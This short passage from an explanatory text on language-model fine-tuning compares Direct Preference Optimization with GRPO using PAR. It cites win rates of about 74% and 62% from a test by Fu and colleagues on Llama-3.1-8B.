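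Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, so it can't use quantised scores. It is a serious alternative where such pairs exist. In Fu and colleagues' test with Llama-3.1-8B, DPO reached a win rate of about 74%, compared with 62% for GRPO with PAR.
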